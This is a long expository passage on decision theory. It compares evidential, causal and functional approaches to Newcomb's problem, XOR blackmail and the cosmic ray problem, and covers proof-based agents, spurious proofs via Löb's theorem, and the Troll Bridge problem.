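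Ellery Eells had already added such a node and reached the opposite result. In his graph, some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes only the choice. Since the agent knows what she has decided, she learns nothing more about the unknown factor from her choice, so she takes both boxes. Spohn explains the difference with two stories about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, a person should avoid having the desire.

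Newcomb's story leaves open whether the decision or something earlier influences the predictor, so both graphs fit it. The graphs also place the decision at different times. In the story, the agent seems to make up her mind in front of the boxes, after the prediction, which is too late to cause it. Spohn replies that she may have been committed all along and only discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. It is hard to accept for someone who has never heard of the boxes before and feels undecided. But if she was already committed, causal decision theory can recommend taking one box without being changed.

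### An agent without a payoff table

The main reply to this view is that stipulating the missing counterfactuals settles the dispute by assumption, because once the payoff of each option is agreed, all that remains is to pick the larger one. Suppose the problem stated that a two-boxer would have received $0 by taking one box. Two-boxing would then be better, and a functional decision theorist could object only that the number was wrong. If the stated figure were $1,000,000, a causal decision theorist would have the same objection.

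An agent in the world is not given the payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent within it, and identifies the agent's best available action. A robot that has read the two-call program has a complete description of its situation. Telling it that the problem is not properly posed does not help, because it will still take one box or both. If its designers supply the missing payoffs, they need a rule for working them out from the description, and a decision theory is partly meant to provide that rule.

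Wolpert and Benford nearly raise this difficulty in a footnote, where they let the agent choose which of their two games to play. With a perfect predictor, Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000. Realist's is worth $1,000,000r + $1,000, which is more only if r is above 0.999. Newcomb's story does not give r, so the agent cannot tell which game is worth more. In the original story, she also has to work out which game she is in, because nobody offers her a choice between them.

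Defenders of the view can answer that the agent often can work out what would follow from a different choice, because her model of the world already includes what depends on what. A driver doesn't need a table to know that the car would have slowed if she had pressed the brake. On this answer, the decision problem is the agent's model, not the written description in a philosophy book, and building the model is a task for science.

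Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that the ordinary story already contains the dependence. If the predictor has merely been lucky, her record is no guide to the next case, and they agree that the agent should take both boxes. If her success is no accident, she must be able to tell in advance, from something about the agent, what the agent will choose. A rational agent's decision has to cohere with the agent's other beliefs, desires and dispositions, and the predictor detects these. The agent's psychology is a common cause of the choice and the prediction. They conclude that a one-boxer who found $1,000,000 would not have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

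They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. The ball has already left the club by the follow-through, so an injured golfer might reason that she can spare her shoulder by stopping the swing right after impact. But she can't play a good first half of the swing without the second half, so she will keep hitting bad shots if she plans to stop.

The analogy is fair for a golfer who plans the whole swing in advance, and it supports Spohn's early decision. It is less convincing for an agent who first considers the boxes after the prediction. Her model can include the fact that her psychology affected both the prediction and her choice, but a common cause, even a lawlike one, does not settle whether she should hold the prediction fixed when she imagines choosing differently. The smoking gene would by law produce both cancer and the desire to smoke, yet most people still think that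 a person with the desire gains nothing by abstaining.

### Stipulations that favour no theory

Some additions to the story would be neutral, in that people with different decision theories could check them in the same way. They could inspect the predictor's records and find out how she makes her forecasts and when she made this one. Such facts can still change what a theory recommends.

A problem that calls the predictor "99% accurate", for example, is incomplete by anyone's standard unless it says which probability it means. Isaac Levi, whom Schmidtz and Wright cite, pointed out that the probability of a choice given the prediction may differ from the probability of the prediction given the choice. Suppose the predictor expects 100 players to take one box and 9,900 to take both, and 99% of each group do as she expects. Then 99 players take one box as predicted, but so do 99 of those she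 expected to take both. Only half of the one-boxers find the million, although 99% of the predictions were right. Evidential decision theory still favours taking one box here, but it would favour taking both if she expected fewer than about one player in 100,000 to take one box.

Facts about causal influence are neutral too, and an agent may be unsure of them. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the prediction, but only the opaque box if they could not rule influence out. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing would be better by $979,000 if there were influence, and two-boxing would be better by only $1,000 if there were none. A causal theorist should therefore take one box if she thinks the probability of influence is above about 0.1%, so the story must rule influence out almost completely to serve as the intended test.

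When the agent became committed is also a question for psychology, though Spohn's advice depends on it. Researchers could also test whether the predictor's success was luck by having her predict the choices of new players in new conditions.

The sentences "the prediction would have been the same whatever she chose" and "the prediction is correct in every possible world" are different. If the agent chooses only once, we could not decide between them from any record of the predictor or experiment on it, and including either one in the problem settles the dispute in favor of one side. "The agent is free to choose" sounds harmless, but it also favors one side if it means Fourny's independent free choice.

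People who have read all of the two-call program's code still disagree about the payoff of the untaken option. Anyone who calls the program an incomplete decision problem is therefore asking for a stated payoff that one side or the other will reject.

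## The view that conditional probabilities are enough

Evidential decision theorists think nobody has to supply the disputed payoff. Before she chooses, an agent is usually unsure what she will do, so she can use her own beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is given each option. She can do this whether or not there is any fact about what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

### Judging an option by what it reveals

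Soares and Fallenstein trace this method to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who ranked acts by their expected value given that the agent performs them. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, show where it differs from the causal method. Let K be everything the agent cannot causally influence, such as the contents of the opaque box. Both theories average the value of an act A over the possibilities for K. CDT weights each possibility by its plain probability, P(K), and EDT weights it by P(K | A), its probability given the act.

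Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they present the case for its weights fairly. Someone who wants to know how much she would get from an act cares only about the worlds where she performs it, and P(K | A) is how likely K is in those worlds. Under CDT, an agent who is nearly certain to take both boxes values one-boxing at about $10,000. If she surprised herself and took one box, she would immediately expect about $990,000. An evidential theorist sees no reason to rank an option by a figure that the agent would abandon as soon as she learned she had chosen that option.

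Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* argues against the majority view that agents need causal knowledge to choose well, drawing on economics and quantum mechanics as well as thought experiments. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed recommends thinking about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause. In his example of a bet on the past, this approach leads Suzie to choose the bet that wins her $1.

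A causal theorist will answer that evidence about the boxes is irrelevant if the choice does not cause their contents. Huw Price doubts that causal facts can settle the matter. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) describes Newcomb problems as a conflict between a principle of choice that responds to causes and one that responds only to evidence, and argues for a modest subjectivism about causation. Price and Liu ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B. If the second answer is right, a causal theorist cannot establish what the choice causes before working out what the agent should do.

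### Choosing as finding out

The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* argues that an agent who makes a choice is learning which possible world she lives in. She is like a car passenger who keeps updating a map of the landscape ahead and experiences her accurate guesses as choices. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has only two possible worlds. In one she takes only the opaque box and finds the million, and in the other she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. A prisoner's dilemma between two people who know that they reason identically also has two possible worlds. In the post's example, either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, or both defect and get $1,000 each. There is no possible world where one cooperates and the other defects, so nobody has to say what would happen in it.

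A commenter objected that drivers steer cars with real steering wheels. This is a fair objection to the metaphor, but an evidential theorist doesn't need it. An agent's deliberation can help produce her act even though she also learns from it what the act will be.

The list of possible worlds is harder to defend as neutral. A causal theorist who thinks the predictor could have been wrong would add two more worlds. If the predictor is 99% accurate, everyone has to include all four, and the list can't be used to rank the choices until someone weights the worlds by their probability given each choice. For Newcomb's problem, the method then gives the same figures as EDT.

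### What the agent must not know

The standard definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(O | A) = P(O and A) ÷ P(A)

If the agent is certain that she will not do A, both numbers on the right are zero, and zero divided by zero has no value. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world always gives probability zero to every act that the agent does not perform, so EDT cannot evaluate those acts.

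Yudkowsky and Soares formulate EDT so that the agent ignores any act she gives probability zero. Suppose she can take $1 or $100 and is certain she will take the $1. She does not consider the $100, so she takes the $1, and her certainty turns out to be justified. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn (1977) with the general point that an evidential agent whose starting probabilities are extreme enough can end up doing anything, whatever else she knows about the world.

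The payoffs in EDT therefore come from the agent's partial knowledge, not from the full description. Suppose two readers of the two-call program both want to rank A's options. One has traced A and knows that it returns 2, so she has no conditional probability for the case where it returns 1. The other knows that both calls run A but has not worked out what A returns. She is certain that the payoff is $1,000,000 if A returns 1 and $1,000 if it returns 2. These figures don't depend on how likely she thinks each output is, as long as she rules neither out.

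Conditional probabilities have an advantage over the rule "change every occurrence of A". That rule gave a different answer when the predictor ran, instead of A, a program that looked nothing like A but always agreed with it. A reader who knows that the two programs agree gets the same conditional probabilities in both cases, and doesn't need to find A in the predictor's code.

But the second reader is uncertain about something that follows from what she knows. In standard probability theory, anyone who is certain of the code must also be certain of its output. EDT works here only for a reasoner who doesn't meet that standard, and it needs an account of what probabilities such a reasoner should have. People seldom know their own brains well enough for this to matter, but it can matter for a program that can read its own source code.

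Some philosophers doubt that an agent can have probabilities for her own acts while she is deciding, even if she knows little about herself. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If he is right, P(A) does not exist, so P(O | A) cannot be calculated as the ratio P(O & A)/P(A).

Treating conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio, might solve both difficulties. P(full | one box) can then have a value even if the agent is certain to take both boxes, but the description does not determine that value. A reader who knows that A returns 2 could set it to 1, which preserves the agreement between the two calls, or to 0, which preserves the prediction. She still has to decide which calls to change.

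### The cosmic ray problem

An evidential theorist might say that nobody should be completely certain what she will do, if only because a cosmic ray could strike her brain and change her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares built a decision problem around this suggestion. An agent can again take $1 or $100, but a ray has a tiny probability of making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

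Taking $100 is plainly better, but EDT's advice depends on what the agent expects of herself. If she expects to take the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck her.

| What she is almost certain she will take | Value of taking $1 | Value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $100 − $1,000 = −$900 |
| $100 | $1 − $1,000 = −$999 | $100 |

Under EDT, an agent takes whichever amount she expects to take, $1 or $100, so her expectation is correct either way. An agent who expects to take $1 does lose $900 on the rare occasions when she takes the $100, because only a ray can make her do it. CDT and FDT both recommend taking the $100, since neither preserves the correlation between the act and the ray when evaluating the options.

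An evidential theorist can question whether the first agent's beliefs are reasonable, because she has to be extraordinarily confident that she is not disposed to take the $100. Suppose that a ray strikes once in a million choices. The $1 looks better only if the probability that she has been struck, given that she takes the $100, is above about 10%. This requires her initial probability of being disposed to take the $100 to be below about nine in a million. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence if she prefers $100 to $1.

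The reply is persuasive for a person with ordinary doubts about herself, but weaker for an agent that already has the belief, because the agent's experience will keep confirming it. EDT is a rule for acting on probabilities, but as Yudkowsky and Soares note, their formula for EDT does not cover how to construct the initial ones.

*Decisions are not about changing the world* avoids the problem by treating the options as attempts. If p is the probability of a ray, then an attempt to take $100 succeeds with probability 1 − p, and otherwise brings $1 and a hospital bill:

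- Attempt to take $100: 100(1 − p) − 999p = 100 − 1,099p
- Attempt to take $1: (1 − p) − 900p = 1 − 901p

The first attempt is better whenever p is below one half. This is the right advice for an agent who is unsure what she will attempt. But if she is certain she will attempt to take the $1, the other attempt has probability zero and she has the original problem again.

### XOR blackmail

The next case, XOR blackmail, does not depend on odd beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein introduced it, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with a house. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay.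 The letter explains all this. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the agent receives the letter. Given that she pays, the house is free of termites and she loses $1,000. Given that she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the money does nothing to the termites. Yudkowsky adds in *termite dilemma* that she makes the predictor's statement true by paying.

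Before any letter arrives, whether she would pay is independent of whether she has termites. The two are correlated once a letter arrives because the predictor writes in only two of the four cases. If t is the probability of termites, an agent who would pay expects to lose $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t), and an agent who would refuse expects to lose $1,000,000t. Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − t), as *Decisions are not about changing the world* also finds.

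The losses are much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends a similar letter asking for $100 million. The expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million for a program that would pay, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

An evidential theorist can point out that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. The same kind of comparison favours one-boxing, since people who take one box end up richer. But among all homeowners, those who would refuse do better, because the predictor writes to them only when they already have termites.

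### What self-knowledge can repair

Evidential theorists developed their best-known defence in response to the smoking lesion case. In this case, which resembles the smoking gene case, a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. EDT seems to advise an agent who would enjoy smoking to abstain, because smoking is evidence of the lesion.

Eells replied that an agent usually knows her own desires. If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, an agent who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt urge. The reference entry *evidential decision theory* describes the same defence in a case where a parasite is correlated with petting cats.

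Yudkowsky and Soares accept the defence in this case and add that if the agent lives among people who all follow EDT, and EDT advises against smoking, then none of them smokes and smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. Her probabilities would be accurate only if most people decided in some other way and she didn't know it. They advise philosophers to give up the example.

In Newcomb's problem, the defence can lead to two-boxing, as it did for Eells. This is awkward for anyone who likes EDT for recommending one-boxing. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* discusses Huttegger's version, in which deliberation gradually removes the correlation between acts and states. Once the correlation is gone, P(K | A) equals P(K), and EDT and CDT recommend the same act.

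Self-knowledge does not solve the cosmic ray problem. If the agent knows that she intends to take the $1, taking the $100 is even stronger evidence that a ray has struck her. If she could also feel that no ray had struck, the correlation would disappear, but taking the $100 would then have probability zero.

Self-knowledge does not help with XOR blackmail either, because the correlation there comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, not from a hidden feature of the agent's psychology. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential agent with perfect self-knowledge would still pay. Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only an act she would still prefer on the assumption that she had decided on it. This also fails, because an agent who expects to pay still sees refusing as a sign of termites. She would refuse if she gave paying a probability of zero, but then somebody has to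 work out the right act beforehand and convince her that she will do it. Her beliefs are also reasonable, since if the predictor is honest and accurate, everyone who holds a letter and refuses to pay has termites.

### Choosing a policy before the news arrives

The reply that does apply to XOR blackmail has the agent choose a policy before any letter arrives. The probability of termites is then t given either policy, so EDT recommends refusing to pay. An agent who keeps to this policy never pays. Christopher Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory uses a similar idea. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, an agent should do whatever she would have wanted, at the beginning of her life, to bind herself to do. The theory recommends one-boxing because that was the best plan, not because one-boxing is good news.

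Isaacs and Levinstein offer another case, without a predictor, where choosing in advance would help. Captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or green light. Red has a 90% chance after tails and a 10% chance after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure any later light is red. The captors then erase his memory, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time.

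John sees red. If he does not pay, he is 90% confident of tails. If he pays, he may be in the second round after seeing green in the first, in which case the two lights cancel out and the probability of tails is 50%. His confidence in tails if he pays is therefore between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should pay for this better news if he dreads torture enough compared with losing the money, even though all paying does is make the light less informative.

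The argument depends on a disputed view about how people should reason when they do not know what time it is, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that it fails on a rival view. They also think a rule like Jeffrey's would plausibly change EDT's advice. If John chose a policy before seeing any light, the probability of tails would be 50% whatever he chose, and he would keep his dollar.

Evaluating policies instead of acts helps in the cosmic ray problem only if the agent is unsure which policy she will adopt, since a policy with probability zero is as hard to evaluate as an act with probability zero. It also requires the agent with the letter to set aside her knowledge that the letter has arrived. An evidential theorist who began with the idea that an agent should use all her evidence now has to say which evidence to ignore.

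### Conditionals without impossible worlds

The zero-probability problem is most severe for an agent that has read its own code. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A, and then takes both boxes. Later it runs A and finds that A returns 2. If it still believes it could have taken one box, it seems committed to a world where A returns 1, which is impossible. There are two proposals for avoiding such worlds.

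According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the acts it performs and the observations it makes. While the agent is unsure what it will do, it can use ordinary conditionals such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and choose the act with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows what it did, every conditional about an act it didn't take is trivially true. An agent that is sure of its act too early can therefore prove misleading conditionals about the others.

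On this view, how a choice is evaluated depends on what the evaluator knows. The robot had two options from its own point of view, but an observer who had already run A would say it had only one, so the observer cannot easily say that the robot chose badly. Replacing ordinary conditionals with conditional probabilities brings the proposal closer to EDT, but it still needs a source for the probabilities of acts that the agent has ruled out.

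The other proposal lets the robot's source code depend on its policy, the whole rule that maps its observations to acts. A program can produce only one policy, so if the robot had taken one box, its code would have been some other program, B, and it would not have learned that its code was A. Nothing in this scenario is impossible. The proposal resembles Schwarz's suggestion that an FDT agent should suppose she is the kind of person who takes one box.

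This second proposal still uses counterfactuals, specifically backtracking ones. If the code had been B, the programmers would have written B, so something earlier would have been different too, perhaps a random event or the initial state of the universe. The robot has to judge which differences are likely. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the programmers would also have copied B into the predictor, and nothing if they would have left A there. The robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with before seeing its code, has to assign a probability to each case.

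Nonrealism avoids claims about what would have happened, but it can move the same decision into the choice of prior. *Egan and Agents* makes that choice explicit. When an act is evidence for something it does not cause, the agent replaces her real conditional probabilities with "fictive" ones that are equal for every act. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is then as likely to be full given either choice, so EDT's formula favors taking both boxes by $1,000, as CDT does.

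The prior can matter even without a predictor. Suppose that a robot chooses repeatedly between going left, which has always paid $10, and going right, which has always paid $5. To evaluate going right, it supposes that it has a program that goes right despite this record. Such programs may be more common in unusual worlds. If the robot thinks that going right pays $100 in 10% of the worlds where it would have such a program, and $5 in the rest, it values going right at $14.50. It therefore goes right and gets $5. Defenders of policy-dependent source code reply that it would be even stranger to suppose that a program built to earn the most money had correctly calculated that $5 was more than $10. That may be so, but the robot still earns $5 less than it would have by going left, and it would have gone left if it had started with a low enough estimate of how often such programs find $100.

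## What follows from the agent's source code

A robot can imagine having a different program, but that does not tell it what would follow if its own program gave a different output. In the physical scenarios, many complete states of the world were consistent with "she takes one box", and the laws of physics did not determine which one to consider. The two-call program has no hidden particles whose states could vary, so its exact text might determine what would follow from a different output.

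A's source code determines what A returns. If A stops and returns 2, anyone can write out its steps as a proof of this in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. But PA then also proves the vacuous conditional "if A() = 1, the program returns x" for every number x, because it proves that the if-clause is false. Logic alone therefore gives one payoff for the option A takes and every payoff for the option it doesn't.

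We can prove the version that ends in 1,000,000 by putting 1 in place of both calls and following the remaining lines, without working out what A returns. To prove the version that ends in 5, however, we must first prove that A does not return 1. So an agent might be able to choose by looking for proofs about its options before it has worked out what it will do. This approach also favours FDT's figure over CDT's, because "A() = 1" is a statement about one mathematical value and cannot be true of one call and false of the other.

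### Choosing by searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure of this kind, building on earlier work by Slepnev. They call it proof-based UDT. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In the version below, A is the agent's program, E is a program that contains the agent and returns the outcome, and the arrow is the "if ... then" of elementary logic.

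```
for outcome in outcomes:        # best first
    for action in actions:
        if PA proves "A() = action -> E() = outcome":
            return action
return first_action
```

The first line goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome the second line goes through the actions. The third line checks whether PA proves that the outcome follows if A returns that action. The procedure returns the first action that passes. If none passes, the last line returns the first action in alphabetical order.

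Soares and Fallenstein run the procedure on a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as in the case of the copied agent.

| Outcome | Action | Does PA prove that the action leads to the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperate | No, because the other program would cooperate too, and the outcome would be 2 |
| 3 | Defect | No, because the other program would defect too, and the outcome would be 1 |
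| 2 | Cooperate | Yes, so the procedure returns "cooperate" |

On the two-call program, the procedure starts with $1,001,000 and finds no proof that either action yields that amount, since the two calls always agree. It then tries $1,000,000, finds a proof that taking one box yields it, and returns that action. The procedure also refuses to pay in the retro blackmail case. The best outcome there is losing nothing, and PA proves that this follows from refusing, because the researcher is studying a program that would also refuse.

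The procedure works without anyone specifying where the agent is inside E. If the predictor runs a differently written program that PA can prove always gives the same output as A, the procedure finds the same payoffs as before. This answers Nesov's objection to the rule "change every occurrence of A", at least when such a proof exists.

No computer could run the procedure as written, because a search for a proof that does not exist may never end. The procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not build a machine that finds it. They are more worried about what happens when the procedure examines certain other programs.

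### A program that always returns Low

Suppose an environment gives a reward of 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. Someone uses the procedure to find the best action available to this agent.

The procedure starts with the outcome 3. If it checks Med before High, it tests whether PA proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". PA proves this vacuously, because it can easily prove that A never returns Med. So the procedure selects Med as the best action, although Med yields 2. If it checked High first, it would give the right answer, but the proof could be just as vacuous.

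This scenario has no predictor or copy, and causal and functional decision theorists would agree that High yields the most. The source code entails that the agent gets 1 from Low, and the environment's code contains everything a reader needs to know about High and Med. But reasoning from "if A() = Med" also involves the agent's code, which contradicts that assumption.

In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts. They want a method that works for any agent, though a defender of the procedure could say that nothing went wrong because a constant program has no options. Someone inspecting a badly designed program needs to know what it should have done, but an accurate description of the program makes the conditionals about its other actions vacuous.

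### When the procedure analyses itself

The fault disappears in an important special case. Soares and Fallenstein credit the argument to Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Suppose that the agent is itself the proof-based procedure, so that it is looking for its own best action. A program can refer to its own code in this way without an infinite regress, by a standard result in the theory of computation. The argument assumes that PA proves nothing false:

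1. Suppose PA proves that the procedure will not take some action, such as Med.
2. PA then also proves, vacuously, that Med leads to the best outcome on the list.
3. The procedure checks the best outcome first, so it takes Med or some other action that PA has linked to the best outcome.
4. It cannot take Med, because PA would then have proved something false.
5. If it takes another action, PA has proved that this action leads to the best outcome. Since the procedure really does take it, the best outcome really follows.

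So either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or there is no action that PA can prove the agent will not take. In the second case, no vacuous proofs can mislead the agent, and it takes the action for which PA can prove the best outcome.

The earlier point that PA can prove what any program returns once it has stopped does not cover this procedure, because it uses an oracle. When the procedure moves on from an outcome, it relies on the oracle's answer that no proof exists, and PA cannot always confirm such answers. A reader who also assumes that PA proves nothing false can often work out what the agent will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, she can prove that it cooperates. In her stronger system, she can then prove that defecting would have yielded 3, or 0, or a thousand. The conditionals guide the agent because its own system is too weak to prove which action it will take. The agent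 and the reader reason about the same code, so the code alone does not explain why the conditionals are useful only to the agent.

The result also covers only outcomes that PA can prove. In an environment with chance, there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular outcome. PA may be too weak if other agents in the environment search for proofs about what this one will do.

### Five dollars or ten

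A different search order can produce a stranger failure. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an agent a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money and gets whichever bill it takes.

The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though nobody would expect a proof that $5 is worth more than $10.

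The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence P, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. This is surprising because the assumption sounds harmless, and we might expect PA to prove it for every sentence, not only for the sentences PA proves outright.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

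1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent will find the proof, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

This reasoning uses only the code of the agent and the universe, so PA can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and rejects the $10 in favor of the $5, because the proof shows that taking the $10 implies a low payoff. That conditional is vacuously true, since the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

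The logic contains no mistake, and thinking longer would not help the agent. It also could not discover the error from experience, because it never takes the $10. A person who is sure she will take the $10 may also have odd beliefs about the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to take it. But those beliefs do her no harm, because she still takes the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by having the agent take the $5 if its proof search succeeds and the $10 by default. An agent that searched through proofs from shortest to longest, and accepted the first one it found about both payoffs, would take the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they do not get much longer as the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replace the universe's code with a complicated program that gives the same results,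 the correct proof has to work through the complications but the spurious one does not, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

### Uncertainty and experiment

Demski and Garrabrant argue that spurious proofs remain possible even if the chance of hardware failure keeps an agent from being certain what it will do. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still find a spurious proof about that case. If the agent would take one of the bills only because of a hardware fault, it will associate that bill with faults, as in the cosmic ray problem.

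The agent could instead learn by trying. In machine learning, epsilon-exploration means taking a random action in a small fraction, epsilon, of cases. An agent that cannot predict when it will explore will sometimes take the $10 and find that it pays $10. This solves the problem for the two bills.

Learning from random actions works less well when someone is predicting the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a single theft worth punishing, so the applicant could learn that stealing pays. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant whose normal policy was to steal.

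In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learned payoffs by exploring would arrive at CDT's figures. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, and the predictor foresees its normal choice but not its random ones. Whenever it explores by taking one box, it finds that box empty and gets $0. If it normally took one box, it would get $1,001,000 whenever it randomly took both. In either case it learns that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. These payoffs are real, but they show what follows from an unpredictable choice, while a functional decision theorist wants to know what would follow if the agent took one box as a matter of policy.

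### Taking the action one has proved one will not take

Nesov proposed a rule to prevent spurious proofs. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately.

The rule never takes effect if PA proves nothing false. If PA proved that the agent will not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So no such proof exists, and the agent can't reach a vacuous conditional by first proving what it will do. This strategy is called "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses.

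Benson-Tilsen shows that something like this rule is unavoidable for a class of simple agents. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, every payoff for that action is provable, so the agent records the first one it checks. Otherwise it records the true payoff.

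With the two bills, the result depends on how each list is ordered. If the list for the $5 bill starts with $5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with $0, the agent takes the $5, by another argument from Löb's theorem. If both lists start with $10, it takes the $10, because a proof that it would not take the $10 would lead it to record $10 for that bill and take it. Putting the highest payoff first therefore has the same effect as Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best result when the designer knows just the available actions and the possible payoffs.

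The guarantee applies only in what Benson-Tilsen calls a transparent universe, where PA can prove the true payoff of whatever the agent does. The payoff must also depend only on the agent's action. He is not wholly satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. He leaves open whether an agent that could edit its code would delete the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. In one framework he considers, taking any action that has probability zero may ensure only that the action's probability is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction.

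The agent gets sensible conditionals because its designer chose a rule that stops its formal system from ruling out either option. This is odd when we ask where payoffs come from, because the rule adds no facts about the $10 bill and never changes what the agent does by being triggered.

### The troll under the bridge

The rule can also lead to a bad choice. The forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and taking a slower route through the stream is worth 0.

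In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. Practically all mathematicians think PA is consistent, so crossing should be safe. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, and the agent acts only on what PA proves. It reasons like this:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross anyway.
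2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing leads to something better.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action that I do take, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent takes the stream. An agent that needs a proof of safety has a reason to stay off the bridge, since no such proof exists. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong, because it reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

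An agent that uses probabilities can't be defended even in this way. In this version of the problem, the agent takes any action to which it gives probability zero, which is a form of Nesov's rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that it would cross for that reason. Crossing should then be worth 10 × 0.999999 − 10 × 0.000001 = 9.99998, far more than the stream. But a similar argument from Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it values crossing at −10. It would stay off the bridge even if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10.

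A commenter on the post finds the reasoning sane. An agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The post's author replies that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a madman would play it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move that looks mad only because she avoids it. This reply seems right about how people evaluate moves, but it does not tell a formal agent which of its proofs to ignore.

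The post also compares the agent to one that follows EDT in the smoking lesion case. Both agents treat their own action as a symptom of a hidden defect. Proof-based agents add "I cross" to what they know and look at what follows, as they would with an observation.

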